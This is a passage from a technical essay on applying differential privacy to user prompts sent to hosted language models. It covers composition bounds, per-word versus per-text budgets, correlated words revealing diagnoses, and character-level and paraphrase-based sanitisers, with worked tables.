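Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, replaced the first term with a smaller one:

n × ε × tanh(ε/2) + ε × √(2n × ln(1/δ))

Here tanh(ε/2) equals (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is always below 1. They also found the exact optimum, the smallest total that holds for every possible sequence of ε-private steps. The table applies these results to a 200-word text at δ = 10^-5.

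| ε per word | Simple sum | 2010 formula | 2013 formula | Exact optimum | Largest average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 8.9 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 200 | 411 | 160 | 142 | 92 |
| 3 | 600 | 11,655 | no saving | 600 | 543 |

At ε = 0.1 the saving over the simple sum is substantial. At ε = 1 the 2010 formula gives a worse total than the sum. The 2013 formula lowers the total from 200 to 160, but 160 is no more useful to the user. For a text of this length, the 2013 formula saves nothing once ε passes about 1.6.

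Short texts gain even less. With the same δ, the 2013 formula gives a smaller total than the simple sum only above about 25 words at ε = 0.1 and about 80 words at ε = 1. These counts include only the words that differ between the two candidate texts, so the formula gives no improvement at either ε when the secret changes only five words.

The last column of the table shows the average evidence the provider gains, rather than the worst case, measured as the logarithm of the ratio. With randomised response, a true word moves the logarithm of the odds by ε in the right direction and a false word by ε in the wrong direction. At ε = 1 the average gain is therefore 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462 per word. In general it is ε × tanh(ε/2), and no ε-private method can exceed that. For small budgets this is close to ε²/2, which is why the loss at ε = 0.1 is so small. As ε grows, tanh(ε/2) approaches 1 and the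 average approaches the cap.

The average also grows in proportion to the number of words. The square root in the formulas covers only the random variation around that average. At ε = 1, five differing words give an average gain of 2.3, or odds of about 10 to 1, and 200 differing words give 92. Better accounting can remove the allowance for unusually large random variation, but the provider still receives the evidence it typically would.

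There is little to gain from better general formulas. In the cases plotted in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015), the 2010 formula is 30% to 40% above the optimum and the 2013 approximation is about 20% above it, much as in the first row of the table. Any further reduction requires knowing more about the sanitiser than its ε. For example, *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a tighter result for methods that also limit the absolute difference between output probabilities.

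Some sanitisers stay below their cap. In the earlier example, SanText's ratio between "aspirin" and "ibuprofen" was 1.65 at ε = 1, although the guarantee allowed 2.72. The exponent was therefore about 0.5 instead of 1. If every word of a 200-word text had that exponent, the total would still be 100.

### How distance hides the growth

Papers on metric differential privacy often report an ε that stays the same however long the text is. Feyisetan and colleagues, for instance, prove that CMP satisfies the guarantee for a string of any fixed length with the same ε as for a single word. The proof multiplies the caps as before. The exponent is ε × d(x, x′), where the distance between two strings is the sum of the distances between their words:

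d(x, x′) = d(x₁, x₁′) + … + d(xₙ, xₙ′)

The number of words now counts toward the distance instead of the budget. Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum (2022), in *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy*, argue that this hides the linear growth and makes ε look smaller than it is. They illustrate it with two writers, one who puts expressions of time first ("Today I feel great") and one who puts them last ("I feel great today"). In a longer version, the two sentences are "Today I feel great and will get a coffee" and "I feel great and will get a coffee today".

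The longer pair reveals no more about the writers' habits than the shorter one. But moving one word to the end shifts all the others by one place, so the sentences differ in all four positions in the short pair and all nine in the long one. If the words at each position are 5 units apart (an invented figure), the distances are 20 and 45. At ε = 1 the caps are e^20 and e^45, yet a paper would report ε = 1 for both.

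A distance that ignored word order would treat both pairs as identical. The guarantee would then require the sanitiser to produce any given output with the same probability from either sentence, which it can't do if it keeps words in their places.

The summed distance has the k-word refinement built in, because words that match add nothing to it. If two long prompts differ only in that one has "ibuprofen" where the other has "aspirin", and those words are one unit apart, the distance between the prompts is 1 whatever their length, and the cap at ε = 1 is 2.7. Quoting ε without the distances is misleading. The distances also limit how much the sharper formulas help. At ε = 1, two words that are 2 units apart count as a budget of 2, and at that budget the 2013 formula saves nothing on 200 words.

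Like per-word budgets, document budgets are not comparable across sanitisers. Meisenbacher and colleagues tested three sanitisers on Yelp reviews with the same document budget of 208. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average similarity in meaning between output and original was 0.17 for CMP, 0.42 for SanText+ and 0.86 for 1-Diffractor. The same budget allows very different amounts of noise because one unit of distance is a step through a 300-dimensional embedding for CMP but a single place on a list for 1-Diffractor. SanText+ also leaves most common words unchanged, which raises its score.

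For the same reason, a user who switches sanitisers halfway through a conversation has to add the products of ε and distance rather than the two values of ε. Those products depend on which two texts the provider is trying to tell apart.

### Sentences the guarantee does not cover

All these caps apply to pairs of sentences with the same number of words. A word-by-word sanitiser keeps the word count, so a provider that receives nine words knows the prompt had nine. Mattern and colleagues point out that this breaks the ordinary definition of differential privacy. The probability of a nine-word output is 1 for a nine-word prompt and 0 for a ten-word prompt, and no multiple of 0 reaches 1. Allowing a failure probability δ doesn't help, because δ would have to be 1.

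Papers deal with this by claiming the guarantee only for texts of equal length. Sentence length often reveals nothing sensitive, but a provider choosing between "Can I take ibuprofen?" and "Am I having a stroke?" can tell which one the user sent by counting the words, at any ε, including zero. A sanitiser could pad every prompt to the same length with random words, but the hosted model would then have to interpret the padding.

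A similar gap opens when a sanitiser deliberately leaves some words unchanged. CusText+ does this with stopwords, as do the tests in two papers on dividing a document's privacy budget, *Spend Your Budget Wisely* (Meisenbacher, Lee and Matthes, 2025) and *A Systematic Exploration of Text Decomposition and Budget Distribution* (Meisenbacher, Kleinert and Matthes, 2026). Both papers use the stopword list from NLTK, a widely used language-processing toolkit. That list includes "he", "she", "not" and "now". The sentences "I am not taking the tablets" and "I am now taking the tablets" differ only in a word that the sanitiser would send as written, so the ratio between their output probabilities is infinite, whatever budget the other words have.

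When a rule exempts a word, the provider knows the rule, so the guarantee applies only to pairs of sentences that have the same exempt words in the same places. The budget does cover a word that survives because CMP or SanText happens to return the original, and the provider can't be sure when this has happened.

Words outside the sanitiser's vocabulary have no embedding, and so no distance from other words, which means the proofs don't cover them. If the sanitiser passes them through, as CusText did in its developers' tests, the provider sees them as written. If it deletes them, the text's length changes. Replacing each with a fixed marker hides the word but reveals that it was rare. Replacing each with a random word from the vocabulary would hide it better, but the hosted model could not use the result.

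### Repeated words and long conversations

A prompt about ibuprofen may mention the drug several times. Most sanitisers make a fresh random draw for each mention, and each draw gives the provider more evidence about the original word. Asi and colleagues describe a user who sends the message "Hello!" 50 times. A method that protects each message separately allows the probability of the same output to differ by a factor of up to e^(50ε) between that user and an otherwise identical one who never sends it.

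In the earlier four-word SanText example, "ibuprofen" stayed unchanged 53.2% of the time at ε = 1 and became "aspirin" 32.3% of the time, so one output is weak evidence about which drug the user wrote. But the original word is always the most likely output, so a provider that knows which outputs came from the same word can guess that word by picking the most frequent output. After 50 mentions, "ibuprofen" appears more often than "aspirin" about 94% of the time.

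The program could choose a replacement for "ibuprofen" once and use it throughout. By the post-processing rule, repeating an output that the provider already has uses no more of the privacy budget. However, the provider could then see the pattern of repetition. If the third and seventh words of the output differ, the third and seventh words of the prompt must have differed too. The guarantee would therefore not hold between prompts with different patterns.

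Asi and colleagues propose a definition that protects whether a person has ever used a word, no matter how many times. Their example is a student who doesn't want parents or teachers to learn whether the student ever texted a curse word. They developed the definition for collecting statistics and training models on many people's data, where the noise can go into a count or a model update. That approach does not directly produce a readable prompt for a hosted model.

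Whole prompts can repeat as well. A user who dislikes an answer may send the same question again, and if the sanitiser draws new noise each time, ten attempts raise the cap on a five-word secret from e^5 to e^50 at ε = 1. Some chat programs also resend the earlier messages with each new turn. In a conversation of ten 50-word messages, sanitising each message once gives a total ε of 500, while sanitising the whole history at every turn gives 2,750. The program can easily avoid this increase by storing the sanitised version of each message and resending that copy.

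Privacy loss still adds up across separate messages about the same subject. If someone mentions diabetes once in each of 30 prompts over a year, at ε = 1 per word, the sanitised prompts could be up to e^30 times more likely under that history than under one that mentions another illness instead. This matters most for a user who is logged in, because the provider can link the prompts through the account. Hu and colleagues describe a similar problem when phones jointly train a model on what their owners type. One person may contribute thousands of words, and protecting each word separately can still leave that person identifiable. Researchers in that field therefore also use guarantees that cover a user's entire history. A strict version for word-level sanitisation would be a lifetime budget, and a budget of 10 at ε = 1 per word would let the user send ten words in total.

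The privacy budget also adds up when a method randomises units smaller than words. The method in *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026), for example, randomises single characters, so the sum has a term for every character.

### A fixed budget per word or per text

A sanitiser can give every word the same ε and let the total grow with the text, or it can divide a fixed total equally among the words. Meisenbacher and colleagues call these unbounded and bounded budgets. The table compares them for a secret that appears in five words, treating both as ordinary local differential privacy budgets to keep the numbers simple.

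| Length of text | Total at ε = 1 per word | Exponent for the secret | ε per word with a total of 200 | Exponent for the secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 20 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| 200 words | 200 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 words | 1,000 | 5 | 0.2 | 1 |

With a fixed budget per word, the limit on how much can be revealed about a secret does not depend on the surrounding text. With a fixed total budget, a secret gets strong protection in a long text but almost none in a short prompt. But a fixed total also puts the same limit on what any text can reveal overall, which matters more when the secret is the writer's identity, because style can show in nearly every word.

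With the total budget of 208 in 1-Diffractor, a 20-word review gets 10.4 per word. By the formula for a single list, each word then has a 99.99% chance of staying the same, so the review would almost certainly come out unchanged. A 1,000-word review gets about 0.2 per word and keeps roughly 10% of its words.

Meisenbacher and colleagues argue that researchers should fix the total budget when they compare sanitisers, because otherwise long and short texts in the same test have different guarantees. They tested SanText+ on the three collections with per-word budgets of 1, 2 and 3, and then with the matching fixed totals. The fixed total produced text closer in meaning to the original in all nine comparisons. For Enron emails at the strictest setting, the similarity score rose from 0.34 to 0.42. The fixed total also made it easier for attackers to identify the author in many of the tests.

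The team suggests that variation in text length explains these mixed results, since long texts get a smaller budget per word than short ones. The two effects don't cancel out. Suppose a collection has one text of 20 words and another of 380. The average is 200 words, so a base value of ε = 1 per word gives each text a total of 200. The short text gets 10 per word and the long one 0.53, for an average of 5.3. Whenever lengths vary, giving every text the same total raises the average per-word budget across texts above the base value. Part of the improvement in similarity therefore comes from adding less noise to texts that are shorter than average.

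A fixed total ε can be divided unevenly among the words. In *Spend Your Budget Wisely*, Meisenbacher and colleagues score each word by how sensitive it is likely to be, using clues such as whether it is a name and how much the text's meaning changes without it. Words with higher scores get a smaller ε and so more noise. Compared with an even split, this generally improved the protection the team measured, but it nearly always made the text less useful and less coherent.

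*A Systematic Exploration* extends this to 180 combinations of methods, datasets and total budgets, which range from 5.2 to 935. Meisenbacher and colleagues also group words into phrases of up to four words and replace each phrase as a unit. They score each result by the share of usefulness it keeps minus the share of privacy risk that remains. How the program divided the text and how it shared out the budget both affected this score slightly, even when the total was the same. The best and worst ways of sharing the budget differed by 0.03 on average, and the size of the total explained about 15 times as much of the variation in scores as either choice.

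Both papers add up the individual budgets to get the document budget. But basic composition requires each budget to be set without using the private text, and a program that scores the words uses that text to set them. Suppose a user gives two yes-or-no answers with a total budget of 4, and the true answers lead the program to split it 2 and 2. The program then sends both true answers with probability 0.881 × 0.881, or 77.6%. If the opposite answers would have led to a split of 4 and 0, they would produce the same output with probability 0.018 × 0.5, or 0.9%. The ratio is 86, although a total budget of 4 should cap it at 54.6. An even split avoids this problem because it depends only on the length of the text, which the output reveals anyway.

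## The case that the guarantee covers the wrong thing

The total privacy budget for a text limits how well the provider can tell it from another text. But most people who want privacy are trying to hide a fact, such as an illness, a pregnancy or a plan to leave a job. Many different wordings can reveal the same fact, so a sanitiser can change the words without hiding it.

### Hiding the drug but not the illness

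Suppose a user asks, "Can I drink wine while taking metformin?" and the sanitiser sends, "Can I drink beer while taking glipizide?" Both drugs treat type 2 diabetes. The provider can't be sure which one the user takes, but it can still infer the diagnosis.

Ganesh and colleagues attribute this problem to the fact that the bound is relative. Differential privacy makes an input hard to distinguish from its neighbours, so it does not hide what all the neighbours have in common. Under metric differential privacy, many neighbours of a drug's name will be the names of drugs for the same illness.

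The guarantee is therefore weakest where many users need it most. Someone with diabetes may not mind the provider knowing which diabetes drug they take, but may care a great deal whether it can tell that they have diabetes rather than a sports injury. At ε = 1, the cap for two words six units apart is about 403. Lowering it to 2.7 requires an ε of about 0.17, which also lowers the cap for words one unit apart from 2.7 to 1.18. The output then reveals almost nothing about which drug the user meant, so the hosted model can't give useful advice about it.

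Ganesh and colleagues describe this as having to "over-protect" the vectors to protect the meaning. They doubt that better embeddings will solve the problem, because closeness between vectors is not the same as closeness in meaning. For example, "insulin" and "oestrogen" may lie close together because both are hormones, but they suggest quite different patients.

How much this matters depends on what the user wants to hide. One of the paper's imaginary users wants a chatbot's help in training for a marathon but doesn't want targeted advertising. Ganesh and colleagues think differential privacy could suit this user, who plans to check the advice anyway, but they say it is unclear whether the protection from advertisers would be strong enough. An advertiser needs only the general topic, and "triathlon" is nearly as useful as "marathon" for targeting ads for running shoes.

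A replacement that does change the topic can cause a different problem. Paudel, Mandal and colleagues, in *Sanitization or Deception?* (2026), studied language models that rewrite posts to hide the writer's age, income or other traits. They argue that a fall in an attacker's accuracy does not prove that a method protects privacy, because the attacker may have become confident of something false. In one of their examples, rewriting a post about a first baby to mention having a child during mid-term exams would hide the parent's real age but suggest a student in their early twenties.

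Word-level sanitisation can mislead in the same way. In the earlier four-word example, SanText turned "ibuprofen" into "insulin" 11.9% of the time at ε = 1. A provider that knows how the sanitiser works can allow for this, but an advertising company that receives the prompt through a tracker may record that the user has diabetes. The guarantee limits how much evidence the output contains but does not protect the user from a reader who misinterprets that evidence.

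### No natural unit of secrecy

Every differential privacy guarantee needs a unit, the thing whose value the output should not reveal. For a hospital database, the natural unit is one patient's record. The early word-level methods used what Meisenbacher and colleagues call the "one user, one word" model, which treats a single word as the whole database. This model suits a survey with one-word answers, but a prompt has no equally obvious unit.

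Ganesh and colleagues describe the choice of privacy unit as a dilemma. If the unit is the entire conversation, the sanitiser has to add so much noise that the text becomes useless, but if it is a single word, the adversary can often work out the sensitive information from the surrounding words.

*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) shows why it is hard to find something in between. The paper is about training data, but its examples apply equally well to prompts. In one, Alice texts Bob that she is getting a divorce. Bob asks her about custody of her children, then tells Charlie the news. Deleting Alice's message leaves Bob's two messages, which reveal the same secret even though his question never mentions divorce. To recognise that question as sensitive, a program would need information about Alice's life and about when people usually ask about custody.

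Even a secret with a fixed format can be written in a way that a program won't recognise. The same paper notes that people can write an email address in words, as in "first initial last name at gmail dot com". Most of those words are common, so a sanitiser that doesn't change common words would leave much of the address intact.

The element-level definition of Asi and colleagues, which can hide whether someone has ever used a word, uses an intermediate unit, a cluster of related data, such as all visits to pages on one website. But the definition requires each item to belong to exactly one cluster, and a word can fit several. "Custody" can relate to a divorce, an arrest or a bank account, and a single sentence can reveal both a divorce and a debt.

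A prompt may also contain other people's secrets. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* describes an Enron employee who emailed his wife's social security number to a colleague to arrange insurance. If he had put it in a prompt, he would have chosen the privacy budget even though much of the risk would have fallen on her.

### When every word points to the same diagnosis

Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala made a similar argument about databases in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011), years before anyone applied differential privacy to prompts. They challenged the popular claim that differential privacy makes no assumptions about how the data was generated. They argued that removing one person's record removes all evidence of that person's participation only if the records are independent.

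In one of their examples, Bob joins a social network and introduces Alice to Charlie, and the two then connect. Hiding Bob's entry and his own connections would not hide the link between Alice and Charlie, which exists only because he joined. The paper's title refers to a theorem about the limits of any privacy method. If a method's output can reliably distinguish some databases, there is some way of generating the data that lets an attacker use the output to learn a yes-or-no secret they previously had only even odds of guessing.

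The words of a prompt are far from independent. Suppose a user asks, "Should I take less insulin if my glucose drops after I cut carbohydrates?" and the only other plausible original is, "Should I take less lithium if my mood drops after I cut caffeine?" Lithium treats bipolar disorder, so the two questions reveal different illnesses. The provider initially considers them equally likely. They differ in three words, and for each of these the sanitiser uses randomised response at ε = 1 to choose between the two candidates.

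If the three words were independent, the provider could be at most 73.1% sure that the user wrote "insulin", whatever the other outputs were. But hardly anyone would ask about insulin, mood and caffeine in the same question, so evidence for "glucose" or "carbohydrates" is also evidence for "insulin". If all three outputs are words from the diabetes question, the provider can be 95.3% sure of "insulin".

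Adding more noise to the sensitive word doesn't solve this. Suppose the sanitiser deletes "insulin" and randomises the other two words. Both stay the same 53% of the time, and the provider is then 88.1% sure that the missing word was "insulin". If the sanitiser had instead replaced "insulin" with "lithium" at ε = 1 and left the other two words unchanged, the provider would still be 73.1% sure that the user wrote "insulin".

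None of this violates the per-word guarantee, which compares prompts that differ in only one word. Here it compares the insulin question with an odd question about lithium, glucose and carbohydrates. The output can't provide much evidence for one over the other, but the provider had already ruled out the lithium question because nobody would write it.

Kifer and Machanavajjhala later proposed Pufferfish, a framework that takes such dependence into account. A designer states which facts are secret and what an attacker might assume about how the data depend on them. *Privacy-preserving Analysis of Correlated Data* (2016) applies the framework to cases such as repeated measurements of one person's physical activity, and identifies a shortage of suitable mechanisms as the main challenge. For prompts, Pufferfish would also need a list of secrets and a model of how people write about them. The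 designers of word-level methods chose to treat all words alike so that nobody would have to draw up such a list.

### What differential privacy never promised

Defenders of differential privacy reply that it was never meant to prevent this kind of inference. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed the stronger goal that access to a statistical database should reveal nothing about a person that an observer could not learn without it. Dwork's 2006 paper *Differential Privacy*, which introduced the term, shows that no useful database can achieve this in general.

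Her example treats a person's exact height as a secret. Suppose an observer knows that the radio host Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The observer learns little about her height from this alone, but can work it out once a database publishes the average height of Lithuanian women, even if Gross is not in the database. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) extends the argument to noisy outputs and concludes that "the obstacle is usefulness itself". If readers learn anything new from a release, some piece of outside knowledge could turn that into a disclosure.

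The guarantee of differential privacy is therefore narrower. Dwork acknowledges that a harmful disclosure can still happen, but assures each participant that her data will not cause it and that she could not have prevented it by staying out of the database.

Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, use this idea to explain why researchers disagreed about independence. They imagine Ada and her son Byron answering a survey about a genetic disease. Each person's answer reveals something about the other's condition, so the survey's output can contain evidence about Ada from both answers, which is Kifer and Machanavajjhala's concern. But changing only Ada's answer would change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, however closely the two conditions are related.

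Differential privacy thus limits the effect of one data point on the output. This limit holds without assuming independence, whereas a limit on everything an observer could learn about Ada would require that assumption. Tschantz and colleagues link this to a distinction by Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, between "secrets about you" and "secrets from you". Ada's condition is a secret about her, and anyone might infer it from her son's genes. Her survey answer is a secret from her because she supplied it, and differential privacy protects this kind of secret.

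### When one person supplies all the evidence

This is a good reply for surveys. Tschantz and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. If its developers trained it with differential privacy, each participant would have had little influence on it. Someone could still use it to guess a participant's orientation, but refusing to join the study would not have made that participant safer, because the model would have learned much the same from everyone else.

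The reply is much weaker for a prompt. If the provider infers diabetes from "glucose" and "carbohydrates", the user's own words caused the disclosure, and the user could have prevented it by not sending the question. Neither of Dwork's reassurances applies, and in McSherry's terms the entire prompt is the user's own secret.

The causal view also leads to a higher figure than the per-word ε. In the insulin example, changing the user's illness would change three words, so the total effect could reach e^(3ε). Tschantz and colleagues discuss a similar case with two data points about the same person and topic, such as weight and waist size. They suggest measuring the effect of changing both together, which means adding the two budgets.

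The defenders are right about the definition of differential privacy, but their argument doesn't justify quoting a per-word budget to someone who wants to hide a fact. If the whole prompt is the data point, the guarantee accounts for every word and needs no assumption about how the words depend on one another. However, the document budget is much larger, which means a weaker guarantee.

The reply does hold for what the provider already knew. No sanitiser can remove a provider's knowledge that metformin treats diabetes. If last month's conversations revealed that the user has diabetes, the provider could have known this without today's prompt, so today's sanitiser did not cause the disclosure.

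Dwork and Naor's point about usefulness is a bigger problem for a hosted model than for a survey. They compare a database with an encrypted message, which only the intended reader has the key to decrypt. No key can protect a database in this way, because its legitimate user and the adversary are "one and the same". A provider is also in both roles, since its model has to process the prompt to answer it. If good advice depends on the user taking insulin, the model needs that information. A survey can publish a useful average without revealing much about any one person, but in a prompt the useful information and the secret may be the same.

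This conflict is less severe when the answer doesn't depend on the secret. Someone who wants help with the tone of an email to a manager may mention a diagnosis in passing. The model can improve the tone without the name of the illness, so a sanitiser could in principle hide it and the user would still get a good answer. But a word-by-word sanitiser can't distinguish this email from the insulin question, so it treats the diagnosis the same way in both.

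### Whether a successful reconstruction breaks the theorem

The guarantee can still hold when a language model recovers the original prompt from the sanitised one. The model uses only the noisy text and its general knowledge, so the attack is post-processing, and the caps apply to its guesses. If the attack succeeds, the total cap was loose enough to allow it.

The guarantee does limit how often an attack can succeed. Suppose the original is one of M equally plausible prompts of the same length, any two of which differ in at most k words. An attacker's odds of guessing correctly start at 1 to M − 1, and at ε = 1 seeing the sanitised text can multiply them by at most e^k. The table shows the resulting upper limits under ordinary local differential privacy.

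| Words that can differ | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates | 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 16.9% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 60.0% | 12.9% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 95.7% | 68.8% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

If an attacker reliably beat these limits, the program would have a fault, such as a bug or a design that sends some words unaltered, as the versions that leave stopwords unchanged do. But the theorem does not rule out an attacker recovering 20 differing words at ε = 1. In practice the candidates are rarely equally plausible, and an attacker who starts with a good guess can end up more certain than the table indicates.

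Such an attack still matters to the user, because it shows that the noise did too little to hide the original text in practice. Meisenbacher and colleagues use the term "contextual vulnerability" for the traces of the original meaning that random replacement leaves behind. An attacker can use these traces to infer the overall meaning and then individual words.

A failed attack is also weak evidence of privacy, because a better model may succeed later. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* makes this point about attacks on trained models, and it applies here because a provider can store a sanitised prompt for years. A tight privacy bound would still limit what the later model could learn, but a loose one leaves the user relying on tests against current attacks.

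### What a per-word ε tells the user

Suppose a sanitiser's settings screen shows "ε = 1 per word". If this is ordinary local differential privacy, changing any one word of the prompt and nothing else changes the probability of any given output by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 2.7. For a metric method, the exponent also depends on the distance between the two words.

This guarantee is useful when the secret is a single word and the rest of the prompt doesn't give it away. In "Write a birthday poem for Anna, who likes sailing", the other words don't reveal the name. Even then, a metric method may replace "Anna" with another woman's name from the same region, and so reveal her likely gender and origin.

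The user can't conclude that the provider will be at most 73% sure of any particular word, because the other words may provide more evidence. The figure also doesn't measure how well the prompt hides a fact. To estimate that, the user would have to imagine the prompt they would have written if the fact were different, count the words that would change, and add up their budgets. This is hard to do reliably, because someone with a different illness would probably have asked a different question, perhaps of a different length. The guarantee doesn't cover prompts that differ in length.

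Ganesh and colleagues argue that general-purpose privacy tools can make users complacent, so that they share things they would otherwise have kept to themselves. This is their reply to the argument that an imperfect tool is better than none. A per-word ε could easily have this effect. A budget of 1 is fairly strict for a survey with one yes-or-no question, but in a prompt where ten words depend on the same diagnosis, a budget of 1 per word adds up to 10 for that diagnosis.

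## The case for changing what the noise is applied to

These objections have led some researchers to keep differential privacy but stop treating every word the same. They add the noise to single letters, to a rewritten version of the whole prompt, or only to the names and numbers that the user wants to hide. Others continue to replace words but add more noise to some than to others. Each choice changes how the privacy budget adds up and which secrets stay exposed.

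### Scrambling the letters

In March 2026 a team at Macquarie University proposed adding noise to characters. Their method, in *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy*, applies randomised response to the 94 printable characters other than the space. Each character stays the same with probability

e^ε / (93 + e^ε)

and otherwise becomes one of the other 93, chosen uniformly at random. The program sends the garbled text to the hosted model with an instruction to repair it before doing the task.

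The method relies on the model repairing common words and failing to repair rare ones. In the paper's illustration, the model turns "cbrr/MpondenXe" back into "correspondence", because few English words of that length fit the remaining letters. The noise changes the surname "Harlan" to "W_rlan", which the model reconstructs as "Halld".

At ε = 4, each letter survives only 37% of the time, and all the letters of a six-letter name survive together only 0.26% of the time. The formal guarantee for the name still looks like no protection at all. By basic composition, a word's budget is ε times its number of letters, so the name has a budget of 24, which allows a probability ratio of about 26 billion.

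Both figures can be true. Suppose the original was a random string of six characters. The string the provider receives is 26 billion times as likely to be the original as any one string that differs from it in all six places. But there are about 647 billion such strings, so the original is about 24 times as likely to be one of them as to be the received string. A large worst-case total therefore doesn't by itself make a secret easy to recover. The total limits how far the received string can shift the odds between any two candidates, and the provider may have billions to consider.

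The same budget protects very little when the list of candidates is short. Suppose the provider knows a patient is named either "Harlan" or "Stuart", which have no letter in the same place. At ε = 4, one surviving letter gives odds of about 55 to 1 for the right name, and the provider reaches at least those odds about 93% of the time. The team acknowledges that an attacker with a patient list or staff directory could guess and check, but treats this as a separate threat. A provider that holds the user's earlier conversations may already have such a list.

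### What the hosted models repaired

The team tested the method on 1,304 medical records from the i2b2 collection and on 10,000 Enron emails. The sensitive words were names, locations, email addresses, phone numbers and record numbers. The team used GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.1 8B to try to restore the text. The table shows GPT-4o mini's results on the medical records next to the survival rates the formula gives.

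| ε per character | One character survives | Random six-character string survives | Ordinary words recovered | Sensitive words recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37% | 0.3% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 4.5 | 49% | 1.4% | 18% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 61% | 5% | 43% | 6% |
| 5.5 | 72% | 14% | 70% | 18% |
| 6 | 81% | 29% | 83% | 34% |
| 7 | 92% | 61% | 92% | 74% |

At ε = 4 the names are safe, but the model recovers only one ordinary word in 20. The gap between recovery of names and of ordinary words is widest at 5.5, the setting the team recommends for GPT-4o mini. For Llama it recommends 6. At 5.5, a prompt of 1,000 characters has a document budget of 5,500, so the formal guarantee for the whole text offers very little protection. The protection comes from names being harder for a model to guess than ordinary words.

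At ε = 5.5, asking GPT-4o mini to try again raised the share of sensitive words it recovered only slightly, from 17.9% to 19.3%. The models recovered full names less often than single names, and streets less often than cities. But the scoring counts only exact matches. If a model restores "Stevenson" as "Stephenson", the name counts as protected, although the wrong spelling would still help anyone trying to find the patient.

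Both models date from 2024, and stronger ones may do better. No model can guess a truly random six-character code more often than the third column shows, but names aren't random. The team suggests setting ε against the strongest model available and notes that weaker ones are unlikely to recover more.

The team also compared its method with CMP and with Presidio, Microsoft's open-source redaction tool. Since the budgets aren't comparable, it plotted how many sensitive words stayed hidden against how closely a summary of the protected text matched a summary of the original. At similar levels of protection, scrambling letters generally gave better summaries than CMP, probably because a model can recognise and correct a misspelling but may not recognise a real word in the wrong place as an error.

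Text redacted with Presidio also produced good summaries, because Presidio leaves most of the text unchanged. But any identifier it doesn't recognise, such as an unusual record number, is sent unchanged. Scrambling covers those identifiers too, and the user can adjust its strength. Someone who only wants to hide ordinary names and phone numbers may lose less by redacting them.

### When the secret is a common word

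The team's list of sensitive terms doesn't include illnesses, which matters because the method deliberately gives common words weak protection. The paper cites Kifer and Machanavajjhala's warning about related data, then adds, "But this is precisely what we want!" A provider can infer a diagnosis from the same links between words that the hosted model uses to repair the prompt.

At ε = 5.5, an average of 5.8 of the eight letters in "diabetes" survive, so the provider has few letters left to guess, and the rest of the sentence makes guessing them easier. The team found no consistent link between how common a word was and how often models recovered it. Recovery seemed to depend on how far the context narrowed the choice, and the context of an illness usually narrows it a great deal.

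The method also keeps the spaces, so the provider sees the length of every word at any ε. "Asthma" always produces six characters and "diabetes" eight, which means the guarantee doesn't cover the choice between them.

This design could help a doctor who wants a letter summarised without revealing the patient's name. It does little for a user who asks about their own illness from a logged-in account, because the provider already has the user's name and can read the rest of the prompt.

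### Rewriting the whole prompt

Replacing words one at a time also damages grammar. Mattern and colleagues found that at ε = 8, CMP changed the part of speech of 17% of test words, which probably means an error about every six words. They proposed having a language model on the user's side paraphrase the text instead. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to do this on sentence pairs where all five human raters agreed that one sentence implied the other.

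A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score u and draws one with probability proportional to e^(u/T). The number T is the temperature, and raising it makes the draw more random. This has the same form as the exponential mechanism that SanText uses to pick a replacement word. If the program keeps every score between 0 and 1, changing the prompt can change a score by at most 1, and each draw satisfies local differential privacy with

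ε = 2/T.

DP-Prompt, which Utpala and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same kind of draw without the special training. It prompts an existing local model to paraphrase the document.

The total budget is ε times the number of tokens in the paraphrase, so it grows with the length of the output instead of the input. To fix the total in advance, the program has to limit the paraphrase's length. But the guarantee can cover prompts of different lengths, because the model can shorten, lengthen or reorder the text.

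Paraphrasing weakens the guarantee for small secrets. When CMP sanitises a prompt, changing "ibuprofen" to "aspirin" affects one random draw. When a model paraphrases the prompt, every token it writes can depend on every word of the original, so the same change can affect all of them. In a 40-token paraphrase, the exponent for that one-word secret is 40ε instead of ε times the distance between the two words.

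The budget per token also has to be large for the text to make sense. GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens. Even in the easiest case, where the best next token has a score of 1 and all the others have 0, giving the best token a 90% chance requires 1/T to be about 13, so ε is about 26 per token. A 40-token paraphrase would have a total budget of about 1,040.

Mattern and colleagues report much smaller values, from 0.05 to 10 per token, which they calculate as 1/T, half of what the formula gives. These figures don't fit the text their program produced. If the scores had stayed between 0 and 1, at 0.05 per token no token could have been more than about 5% more likely than any other, and the output would have been a string of nearly random tokens. But on film reviews, the paraphrases were slightly more predictable to a language model than the originals. Results also barely changed as the budget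 grew 200-fold, with similarity in meaning rising only from 0.58 to 0.63.

The program probably left the scores unbounded or drew from a short list of likely tokens. In either case, the stated budgets don't measure the output's privacy. Paraphrasing may still hide a writer's style better than replacing words, but this experiment doesn't show that it can do so with a meaningful guarantee.

### Encrypting names and blurring numbers

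*Prϵϵmpt* (Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues, 2026) changes only selected parts of a prompt. It first runs a detector that labels names, ages, sums of money and similar details, then treats these details according to what the hosted model needs to answer.

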